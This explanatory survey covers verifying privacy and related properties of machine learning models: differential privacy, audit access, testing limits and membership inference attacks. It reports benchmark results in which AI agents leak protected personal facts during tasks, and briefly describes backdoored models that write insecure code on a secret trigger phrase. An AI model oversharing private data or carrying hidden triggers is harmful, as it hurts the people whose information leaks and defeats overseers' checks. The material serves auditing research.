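# Verification of privacy and other hard-to-measure properties of machine learning models

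## What it means to verify a property of a model

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on example data. Developers make claims about their models, for example that a model labels X-rays correctly nine times in ten, that it treats men and women alike, or that nobody can use it to recover the patient records it learned from. Verification means establishing, by proof, test or inspection, whether such a claim is true. An audit is a structured check of such a claim by the developer or an outside party. Verification is narrower than evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "evaluation" for anything that measures or characterises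 a system.

A computer can check some of these claims in minutes. Others, with privacy as the main example, cannot be settled by running the finished model on test data.

### Accuracy, the easy case

Accuracy is the share of examples that a model gets right. To check it, someone sets aside labelled examples that the training never touched (held-out data), runs the model on each of them, and computes

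accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

Checking a property such as accuracy requires only the model, the data and the formula for the metric. The verifier does not need to know who trained the model or why they made their choices, and two people with the same model and data will get the same number. They can also calculate the uncertainty with standard statistics. For example, if a model gets 90% of 1,000 randomly drawn examples right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points.

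*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gave each language model five scores, for performance (accuracy or a similar measure), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Developers uploaded their models to a cloud service, which ran them all on the same data and the same virtual hardware, so nobody had to trust self-reported scores. The service then combined the five scores into one ranking, with half the default weight on performance and the rest split equally among the other four.

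Speed and memory are as easy to measure as accuracy, but fairness is harder to measure this way. The software swapped gendered words or first names in test sentences ("James" became "Jamal") and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same. It measured robustness the same way, using typing errors and paraphrases. Ma and colleagues also tested a dummy program that ignores its input and always gives the most common answer. It scored 100 for both fairness and robustness on all three tasks where they tried it. On one of those tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the top-ranked real model, DeBERTa, scored 92 for fairness and 76 for robustness. The dummy's fairness score was computed correctly, since changing a name cannot change the answer of a program that ignores its input, but it was a poor guide to whether anyone would be treated fairly.

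Ma and colleagues warned that the metric might give people "a false sense of fairness", but kept it because they preferred an imperfect metric to none. They said that a low score shows that a model has room for improvement, but a high score does not show that the model is fair.

The leaderboard had no column for privacy. Every number on it came from running a model on inputs and recording its outputs and the resources it used, but a privacy claim also depends on the training data and on what an attacker might try.

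### What the usual metrics omit

Dynaboard was more ambitious than most evaluation of its time. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences, half on language and half on computer vision, and recorded how each evaluated its models. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data. Only 31 reported whether differences between models were statistically significant, and only 26 gave error bars or another measure of variation. None of the 73 papers from CVPR, a leading vision conference, reported significance. So most researchers left out the uncertainty even in the easy case, where it takes little computation.

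Hutchinson and colleagues trace six assumptions that reduce the question of whether a model is fit for use to the question of what fraction of its predictions are correct. Each assumption is convenient but discards something. The first two are that only consequences matter and that the model's surroundings can be reduced to inputs and correct answers. The next two are that the input can be ignored once the model has made its prediction, and that the effect on each person can be expressed as a number and averaged. The last two are that all errors are equally bad and that the test data resemble the data the model will receive in use.

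Two of the losses happen at the first step. One is provenance, which includes whether people consented to the use of their data, whether the workers who labelled it were treated and paid decently, and how much energy the training used. The other is obligation, meaning whether the model respects rights, law and mechanisms of accountability. Hutchinson and colleagues place privacy leakage in this second category. No accuracy metric can answer these questions. For example, whether patients consented to the use of their data was settled before the model made any predictions.

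Evaluation reports have widened since both works appeared. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares its own reporting format with fifteen earlier formats and tools, including model cards (short standard documents on a model's purpose and limits), audit cards and structured records of test runs. But across 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% still lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, and for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark only one party had reported a result. Statistical practice also seems to have changed little. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which is close to the share of papers that reported significance in the 2022 study, although the two samples are not strictly comparable.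 About half of the benchmarks (53.4%) came with any evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports conclusions about what it is supposed to measure.

### Claims about a model, a training procedure and a system

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' scans and offers it to other clinics through an app. The hospital might say three different things:

- The model labels 90% of held-out scans correctly. This is a claim about the model, meaning the weights as they now stand.
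- The training limited what the model could learn from any one patient. This is a claim about the training procedure, meaning how the weights came to be.
- No clinic that uses the app can retrieve a patient's record. This is a claim about the deployed system, which includes the model but also filters, passwords, usage limits, logs and staff.

Evidence for one of these does not automatically apply to another. A tester who fails to get a record out of the app has evidence about the app, but cannot tell whether the model never memorised the record or a filter blocked the answer. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a part in isolation and applying the conclusion to the whole.

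Claims about the training procedure may be impossible to verify from the weights alone. Two training runs, one with privacy protection and one without, could in principle produce exactly the same weights. The hospital's second claim would then be true of only one run, but examining the weights could not show which run had produced them.

### Differential privacy

The best-developed claim about a procedure is differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It compares two situations: a person's record is in the dataset, or it is missing and everything else is the same. A procedure is differentially private if its output gives an observer little help in telling which situation held. In the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially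 private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker who studies the finished model would have a 1% chance of concluding that Anna has diabetes if her record were not in the data. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, the bound allows the chance to rise to near certainty, so a guarantee at that level is weak by itself.

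Abadi and colleagues describe δ (delta) as the probability with which the plain ε guarantee is allowed to fail, and they want it to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. This threshold matters because a procedure that publishes each record with probability δ satisfies the inequality, even with ε = 0. If δ were one in a million and the dataset held a million people, the procedure would on average publish one person's full record.

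A limit on the probability of an event does not guarantee that the event cannot happen. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its DP software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The DP inequality does not support that guarantee for any ε above zero. NIST's official guidance on evaluating such claims is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

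The "single record" in the definition may be only part of one person's data. If each scan is a record, someone who contributed ten scans gets a weaker guarantee than someone who contributed one, so a DP claim has to include its unit. The ε in the definition is a property of M, the whole randomised procedure. A finished model is one draw from M, so it has no ε of its own.

The standard way to train a neural network with such a guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training takes many small steps. Each step picks a random batch of examples, computes a gradient for each example (the change to the weights that would most reduce the error on that example), averages the gradients, and adjusts the weights. After computing the gradients, DP-SGD clips them by multiplying each gradient g by min(1, C/‖g‖), so that none is longer than a chosen limit C. *How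 to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out that each gradient must be clipped separately before averaging, because otherwise one unusual record could dominate the average. DP-SGD then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ·C to the sum of the clipped gradients, enough to mask what any one example contributed. Finally, it divides by the batch size and adjusts the weights as usual. Every step leaks a little information about the examples, and a bookkeeping method called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all steps into one ε and δ for the run. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists the drawbacks of this protection as lower accuracy, heavier computation and a tendency to amplify existing bias.

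The choice of accountant can greatly change the reported ε. Abadi and colleagues analyze a run of 10,000 steps in which each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4 and δ is 0.00001. The best general rule available before their paper gives ε ≈ 9.34. Their own method, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss in finer detail, gives ε ≈ 1.26. In terms of the factor e^ε, that is roughly 11,000 against 3.5 for the same noise, data and weights. Both figures are provable upper bounds on the loss, but the second is tighter. The ε a company quotes therefore depends on how it calculated the bound as well as on how it trained the model.

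### Proof, test, inspection and attestation

Suppose the hospital now says that it trained its model with ε = 1.26. What could convince a sceptic?

A proof derives the claim from stated assumptions. It is the only kind of evidence that covers every dataset and every attacker, as the definition requires. But it applies to the procedure as written, which may differ from the one that is run. Abadi and colleagues assume in their analysis that each example enters each batch by an independent random draw. They note that in practice people shuffle the examples and split them into groups, because that is faster. Strictly, their proof does not cover shuffling.

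A test runs something and observes the result. For privacy, the test is usually an attack, such as trying to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. An attack that succeeds far more often than ε = 1.26 permits refutes the claim, but a failed attack doesn't establish it, because a different attack might succeed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system seen only from outside.

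Inspection means reading the code, settings, logs and data. It can catch errors that a proof assumes are absent and that an attack may be too weak to reveal. A simple example is confusion over the noise level σ. *How to DP-fy ML* notes that some researchers report σ as a multiple of the clipping limit and others as an absolute amount, so an inspector who finds "σ = 4" in a log must also know which convention was used to work out how much noise the training added. Inspection also depends on the inspector having received the code that actually ran.

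An attestation is a statement by someone in a position to know whether it is true. In a sign-off, for example, a named person records that specified claims are true and that others may rely on them. Similarly, a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed-off part of a processor, can produce a signed record of the code it ran. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies this idea to private training. An attestation does not verify a claim by itself, and its worth depends on what the signer knew and what they stand to lose if the statement is false.

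The hospital's claim needs three kinds of evidence: a proof about the algorithm, an inspection showing that the code implements the algorithm, and some attestation that this code, and no other, produced these weights. Attacks can then reveal whether any of the three is faulty.

### What an auditor gets to see

Which evidence an auditor can gather depends on access. Casper and colleagues give definitions that many later writers have built on:

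| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs | Test sets, attacks by trial and error |
| White-box | Can also see weights and internal activations, and can retrain the model | Stronger attacks that use the model's gradients, study of its inner workings |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, logs, documents, results of internal tests, staff | Review of methods and data, tracing a fault to the decision that caused it |

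"Grey-box" covers the ground between black and white, such as access to the probabilities behind each output.

These kinds of access can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. An auditor with all of the company's documents but no access to the model cannot test it, and an auditor with the complete weights may never have seen the training code. White-box access helps greatly in verifying a claim about the model. For the hospital's ε, it mainly allows better attacks, and checking whether anyone added the noise correctly requires outside-the-box access to the code and logs.

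*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum in any audit, since outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough. Unlike Casper and colleagues, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. The term "white-box audit" alone therefore doesn't specify what the auditors saw. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods in every audit.

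### Who does the checking

Four parties often appear in audits of this kind. The builder is the person or team that designed, trained or integrated the system. An internal auditor works for the same organisation but did not build the system. An outside auditor belongs to another organisation and should have no stake in the result. A regulator is a public authority that decides what developers must show and can penalise those who do not show it.

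The parties on that list who know the most about a model tend to be the least credible. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company can base its statements on deep inside access but lacks the credibility of a party without conflicts of interest, while outside assessors may have that credibility but too little access to judge the risk. Internal auditors only partly solve this problem because they work for the same company as the people who build the model, and Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

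Their proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, the lowest of four "AI Assurance Levels", the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at level 1, recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The full audit report would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to the regulator, but the public might see only a summary or a redacted version.

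## Why privacy resists automated measurement

An auditor with all the weights of the hospital's model could measure its accuracy in an afternoon, but six obstacles prevent them from calculating a privacy score in a similar way. Some of these obstacles come from the mathematics of differential privacy and others from how people use the finished model. Better access removes only some of them.

### The guarantee belongs to the training procedure

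A single output cannot show whether the procedure that produced it is differentially private, as an old survey technique illustrates. Suppose Anna answers the question "Do you have diabetes?" truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. She is then three times as likely to say "yes" if she has diabetes as if she does not, so her rule satisfies differential privacy (DP) with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Boris always tells the truth, so his rule does not satisfy DP for any finite ε. If both answer "yes", the answer alone does not show which rule produced it.

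The auditor of a finished model usually has only one output of the training process, the model's weights. To estimate how probable those weights were with and without a given record in the training data, the auditor would have to repeat the training many times on both versions of the dataset. Otherwise, they have to read the code and rely on a proof of privacy.

A guarantee about the training procedure is hard to observe, but as *Improving Differentially Private Models with Active Learning* (2019) notes, it also covers anything people later do with the output without going back to the data. If the hospital did train with ε = 1.26, it can compress the model or publish its weights, and the guarantee for the original patients still holds. A test result, by contrast, describes only the version of the model that was tested, and the next update may make it obsolete.

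### A failed attack is weak evidence

DP covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including datasets that nobody has collected. Suppose a statistics office publishes the average income of 1,000 people after adding random noise of about $1,000. If everyone earns between $20,000 and $100,000, one more such person moves the average by at most $80, and the noise hides them. An auditor could try thousands of ordinary records without detecting any of them. But a person who earned $1 billion would move the average by about $1 million, and anyone could tell from the published figure that someone very rich was in the data. The procedure gives no DP guarantee at all, because nothing limits how far one record can move the average. (Clipping provides that limit in DP-SGD.)

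The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of record. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to decide whether a given record was in the training data, and their success depends partly on what they know about the population the data came from. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, worked out how much the attacker needs to know in a simple case. The training data are n points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in d dimensions, and the "model" is their average plus noise of size ρ, measured relative to the spread of the data. The attacker sees this noisy average, m reference points from the same population, and one further point, and must decide whether that further point was among the n or is a fresh draw from the population. To succeed, the attacker need only answer "in" for at least 51% of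 members and at most 49% of non-members.

Earlier work had shown that an attacker who knows the population perfectly can succeed once d reaches about n + n²ρ². Haghifam, Smith and Ullman proved that an attacker who has to learn about the population from samples needs at least about n + n²ρ² reference points, and that increasing d does not reduce this number. If the attacker already knows the covariance (how the measurements vary together), about min(n, 1/ρ²) points are enough when d is near that threshold. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, an attacker who knows the covariance needs about 100 reference points, while one who doesn't needs about a million, a hundred times the size of the training set.

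The attacks that auditors use in practice have about as many reference points as there are training points. They use these points only to set the score above which they answer "in", so more data would hardly improve them. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that existing audits may be underestimating the risk, but it is unclear by how much. Their theorem concerns averages rather than neural networks, and it rules out attacks that work for every Gaussian population, which is weaker than showing that one particular procedure resists attackers with few samples. Apart from statistical flukes, though, an attack can err only by understating what a model reveals.

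### The comparison model usually does not exist

Suppose the hospital has a second model that predicts diabetes from age, weight and blood pressure, and it correctly predicts that Anna has diabetes. If the model learned from other patients that people with measurements like hers often have diabetes, it would have made the same prediction without her record. But if it makes the prediction only because it memorised her record, it has leaked her diagnosis. The hospital can't tell which happened from the prediction alone. It would need to compare it with the prediction of a model trained without Anna's record, which it has never trained.

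*The Secret Sharer* (2018), a study of memorisation in neural networks, explains differential privacy (DP) by comparing a model trained on a dataset with one trained on the same dataset minus one record. A researcher who plants one secret in a small dataset can train both models. For a hospital with a million patients, an exact check would require a million more models, each trained without a different patient, and several copies of each because training is random. For a model that took months to train, even one such comparison may require too much computation.

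Auditors therefore train their own reference models (also called shadow models) on similar data with the same method. To do this, they need to know the training method and have data from the same population. The results may also not answer Anna's question about her own record, because many tests measure how well an attacker can tell members from non-members on average. An attack that barely beats chance across all patients may still succeed nearly every time on a few unusual ones.

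### Rare failures escape sampling

Consider a procedure M that publishes its entire dataset with probability 0.001 and otherwise prints the word "done". Let D be a dataset that contains Anna's record, let D′ be the same dataset without it, and let S be the outcome "M publishes D". Then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = 0.001 and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] = 0

The DP inequality becomes 0.001 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. The e^ε term is zero, so M fails DP for every δ below 0.001, whatever the value of ε.

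Suppose a procedure M publishes everyone's records with probability 0.001 and otherwise outputs only "done". An auditor who runs M 500 times has a 0.999^500, or about 61%, chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching the fault. If each run means training a model, even 500 runs are more than most auditors can afford. Someone who read M's source code would find the fault quickly.

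In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) determined how much a tester can learn about DP from a procedure's outputs alone. They assumed that the tester can run the procedure on any database, as often as they like, and see which of n possible values it outputs. The procedure's owner is untrusted and may have designed it to deceive the tester. With probability at least 2/3 in each case, the tester must accept a procedure that meets the stated guarantee and reject one that misses it by more than a tolerance α.

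They first proved that testing privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a test needs r outputs from each database, and a procedure misses the privacy guarantee by more than α. Then for some pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one record, the distributions of the procedure's outputs differ more than the guarantee allows. An attacker who has r outputs and wants to know which of the two databases they came from can generate r more from D and apply the test to both batches. If the original batch also came from D, the batches have the same distribution, which counts as perfect privacy, so the test will probably accept. If it came from D′, the test will probably reject. The attacker can therefore use the test's result to identify the database, and will probably be right.

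This sets a minimum number of outputs that any test must examine. When a guarantee is strict, that minimum can be very large, because even a procedure that narrowly misses the guarantee may produce a great many outputs before the difference between D and D′ can be detected. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that a guarantee that is easy to verify in this way cannot be strong.

The other results depend on the type of guarantee and on what the owner provides. Pure DP means δ = 0, and approximate DP allows a positive δ. In the table, β is the probability of the least likely output under any database. The figures are for a fixed ε and omit constant factors.

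| Guarantee | Tester knows nothing about the procedure | Owner supplies a full, untrusted description |
|---|---|---|
| Pure DP | No finite number of outputs is enough | About ln n/(α²β²) outputs are enough, if β > 0 |
| Approximate DP | At least roughly n, and at least 1/α²; about n/α² are enough | About √n/α² outputs are enough |

Pure differential privacy cannot be tested from outputs alone, because the owner can make a violation arbitrarily rare. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a billion with Anna's record and one in a billion billion without it. The ratio is a billion, so ε is at least 20.7, but a tester will almost certainly never see that output.

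For approximate DP, the number of outputs the tester needs is finite but can be enormous. Gilbert and McMillan regard 0.00000001 as a typical δ. If the tolerance α is equally small, 1/α² comes to 10^16 outputs from each database. The faulty procedure M is easier to detect because its failure is conspicuous when it happens, so a few multiples of 1/δ runs will probably reveal it. A common output whose probability is slightly too high is harder to detect because the tester has to measure its frequency very precisely. The number of possible outputs, n, is also a problem for machine learning. If the output is the full set of weights, even a model with one 32-bit weight has about four billion possible outputs.

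Side information helps because checking a description takes fewer samples than discovering the same facts. The owner states how probable each output is for each database. The tester calculates whether those probabilities satisfy DP, then checks whether the real outputs match them. The tester does not need to trust the owner, because they can reject a description that does not match. With a million possible outputs, this cuts the sample bound for approximate DP by a factor of 1,000, though the factor 1/α² remains. Less detailed information may not help at all. For example, Gilbert and McMillan show that knowing the average output for each database generally leaves pure DP untestable.

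All of these numbers are for a single pair of databases, and nobody can test every pair. A tester can instead draw pairs at random and conclude that the guarantee holds for most of them, but would probably never draw the dataset with the billionaire. So the tester has to accept a weaker guarantee, or the owner has to reveal something about the procedure.

These theorems do not rule out every audit, since they allow for an owner who hides violations on purpose. Gilbert and McMillan note that testing may be feasible when the tester knows and trusts the form of the algorithm. For example, an inspector who has confirmed that the code adds Gaussian noise only has to check how much noise it adds.

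### The same disclosure can be right or wrong

An auditor who could detect every disclosure would still have to decide which ones are violations. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory called contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features that describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. All five must fit the norms of the setting. They do when Anna's doctor sends her diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but sending it to her employer would be a violation because the recipient is wrong. Information can also be about several people, which is the subject of *IDP-Bench* (2026). For example, Anna's genetic test can reveal information about her sister.

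The ε of a training procedure reflects none of this. Someone must write down the norms before a check of contextual integrity can be automated. Recent tests of AI agents, which are language models that can read and write in applications such as email, have required this step.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in working versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp, with invented people and data. For each task, a language model drafted a "contract" listing the protected facts, the people who should not receive them, and other facts that were enough to complete the task. A fact counted as protected only if it belonged to one of 39 fixed types and the language model judged its disclosure inappropriate in each of three roles: someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. A model then compared the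 contract with the text of a privacy law. The agents did not see the contracts.

In one task, a recruiting coordinator asked an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to write an email telling an engineering manager where the job candidates stood. The agent came across a note about a candidate's 2017 misdemeanour and included it. Nobody had asked for the note, and no attacker was involved. *Capable but Careless* (2026) examines this kind of failure, in which a cooperative agent includes more than the task requires.

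On the first run, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least one protected fact in 32.5% of tasks, the lowest share of any agent. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software had the highest share, 94.4%. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, so general incompetence does not explain the leaks. The agents leaked obvious secrets less often than ordinary personal details. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences.

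Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, such as by asking for a complete and self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something. These rates therefore don't represent everyday use, and the differences between agents are more informative than the absolute levels.

Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single run misses many failures here too. If a model reveals a fact with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one disclosure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). A 5% chance on each try becomes 23% over five tries. Their paper, *CIMemories*, tested models given memories of invented users, with an average of 147 facts per user, each of which might be necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others.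 GPT-5, a leading model at the time, had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five tries at each task, the figure was 25.1%.

People sometimes disagree about the norms behind such scores. When Guo and colleagues had a human check 157 protected facts from 50 tasks, the annotator agreed with 94.3% of the labels. Some of the disagreements were about values rather than mistakes. The annotator thought that hotel staff might appropriately learn some of a guest's preferences in order to give better service, and that a scholarship committee might need an applicant's detailed academic record. *CIMemories* leaves such cases out by scoring only facts on which all its simulated personas agreed. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the published dataset has no labels. Scoring only agreed facts is a sensible way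 to count flagrant violations, but it excludes the cases in which people most need guidance.

An assistant can also achieve a low violation rate by withholding information that its task requires. One that never said anything would get a perfect privacy score, much as Dynaboard's dummy program got a perfect score for fairness. Of the models that Mireshghallah and colleagues tested, GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but it shared only 43.9% of the facts that its tasks required. Qwen-3 32B shared 57.6% and had a violation rate of 69.1%. *CI-Work* (2026), which tested agents in business settings, also found that models that shared more of the necessary information tended to commit more violations (a correlation of 0.39).

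Better training may ease the tension. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that kept a small model's violation rate on *CIMemories* below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless-looking fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can make the model worse at judging which remembered facts to share. A good score for one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next version.

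### The leak may lie outside the model

An assistant may reveal Anna's diagnosis although its model never trained on her data, because it can read her calendar, her email and its notes on past conversations. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, argue that an auditor of such a product has to examine the whole system over time. They distinguish four channels through which it can leak:

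- Data-access leakage: the system reads or passes on more private information than the task needs. A shopping agent might send the user's home address to an outside service without ever showing it in an answer.
- Inferential leakage: the system works out something sensitive that the user never disclosed, such as their political interests from the videos they watch. Personalisation depends on inference, so this becomes a privacy problem only when the inference goes beyond what the task needs or the user would reasonably expect.
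- Behavioural leakage: other people learn something from what the system visibly does. Anyone who sees a feed full of one political movement's posts can guess its owner's sympathies.
- Compositional leakage: several pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal something together. A calendar entry, an old conversation and a few recommendations might jointly show that the user is having medical treatment.

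A single event can involve retrieving, inferring, using and disclosing private information. For example, a system might retrieve a medical appointment from a calendar, infer an illness from it and change its recommendations. Someone who watches those recommendations over time could then work out the illness. A test that checks only final answers will miss private data, such as an address, that the system sends to an outside service. Tests also miss compositional leakage, where private information can be inferred by combining several answers, if they check each answer separately.

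Components that each pass their own privacy test can still leak a secret together, because each test covers only one component's output and the secret may follow only from several outputs combined. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios to study this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. In one, the first agent can link customer numbers to names, the second can link customer numbers to purchases, and the third has insurance claims. No agent's data is sensitive by itself, but an attacker who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, has no diagnosed heart condition, and may be worried about his heart.

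With two of the three models tested, agents that reasoned about each question separately refused only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. When the agents pooled their records of past questions and answers, and any one of them could veto a reply, they refused 86% to 90% of the sensitive questions, and 66% to 70% of the harmless requests still succeeded. The attacker started with a correct plan of what to ask, so the experiment is close to a worst case. Still, the improvement came from information that no single agent had, and a test of one agent would lack it too.

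Memory can create this problem inside a single assistant. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented 288 conversation histories. Each history as a whole reveals that a person uses a sensitive service at a certain place and date, although no single conversation does. The researchers then gave the assistant ordinary tasks that did not require this fact. The assistant stated the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases across six memory systems, all tested with the same small language model. Language models judged the responses, and a case counted only if the assistant stated the whole secret in at least two of three tries.

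In a follow-up on 207 of the cases, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and codes that linked one record to another but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. A scanner that searches each record for those three sensitive values would have given the same result before and after the change, although the risk was much lower afterward.

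The software around a model also affects how much the model leaks. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks when run in Claude Code and 43.6% when run in OpenClaw, another agent framework. An audit of the model alone could not have predicted this difference, because both setups used the same model.

A DP guarantee for the training data remains valid in such a system, but it does not cover what the assistant reads after training. Salha-Galvan and Xu therefore want auditors to follow long interactions, inspect how information flows inside the system, look for indirect leaks, and measure usefulness alongside privacy. They acknowledge that such audits provide no formal guarantee. Developers can currently prove the DP guarantee for the training data, but can only gather evidence that the whole system protects privacy.

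### Which other properties have the same problems

Robustness means that a model's answers stay correct when its inputs change slightly. The weights determine the answers, so robustness is a property of the finished model, and testing it doesn't require knowing how the model was trained or building a comparison model. But the claim covers every small change, so a failed attack again proves little, and random testing can miss rare failures. The setting matters less than it does for privacy, although someone still has to decide which changes should not affect the answer.

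Hidden behaviour, such as a model writing insecure code only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, is also present in the weights. A tester who knows the phrase can demonstrate the behaviour in seconds. For everyone else, it is an extremely rare failure, because ordinary test prompts almost never contain the phrase and nobody can try every possible prompt. Once someone has found such behaviour, people usually agree on whether it is a fault.

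Fewer of these difficulties apply to fairness between groups. To check whether a model makes errors equally often for men and women, a tester needs labelled data for both groups and can calculate a margin of error, as with accuracy. Small groups are harder to test because there are fewer examples. The comparison is again missing when the claim is about one person, such as whether a woman would have received a loan if she had been a man with an otherwise similar life. Norms matter as much as they do for privacy, because people disagree about which differences are unfair, and the answer may differ between lending and medicine.

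Verifying a developer's claim to have deleted someone's data from a trained model raises almost all the same problems as verifying privacy, although the deletion request usually specifies which data to remove. The answer still depends on the model's training history, and the verifier still lacks a comparison model trained without the data.

The sixth obstacle applies to all four properties. A filter can hide a model's weakness from a tester, and a loan officer can apply a fair score unfairly. An outside tool can supply the phrase that triggers hidden behaviour, and a deleted record can remain in a search index that the assistant still reads.

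## Testing whether a record was in the training data

The most common way to audit a model's privacy is to attack it with membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the technique to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* and tried it on models trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, for which membership alone is sensitive. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, someone who learns that Anna's record was among them also learns that she probably has the disease.

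### From a score to a decision

Most attacks compute a score for the record and compare it with a threshold, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). The usual score is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about a record. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss is −ln p, so the loss is about 0.02 at p = 0.98 and 0.69 at p = 0.5. Training reduces the loss on the training examples, so a low loss hints that the record was among them. The simplest attack uses one threshold for all records and labels a record "in" if its loss is below that threshold.

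*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) found that this attack could reliably identify non-members, but not members, for a model trained on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. When half of the test images were members, the attack was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the evidence of membership should have been strongest, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it classified as non-members, it was always right.

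A low loss on a record doesn't by itself show that the record was in the training data, because some records are easier to predict than others. Any competent model gets a low loss on a typical scan of a healthy lung, even if it never trained on that scan. The attacker needs to know what loss to expect on the particular record from a model that trained on it and from one that didn't.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

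Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) estimates both expectations with reference models. To test whether Anna's scan was in the hospital's training data, the attacker:

1. Trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with Anna's scan (IN models) and half without it (OUT models).
2. Records the probability p that each reference model gives to the correct answer for her scan, and converts it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which has a roughly Gaussian distribution.
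3. Calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of φ, separately for the IN and OUT models.
4. Gets the same value, φ_obs, from the hospital's model and computes the likelihood ratio

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

5. Answers "in" if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

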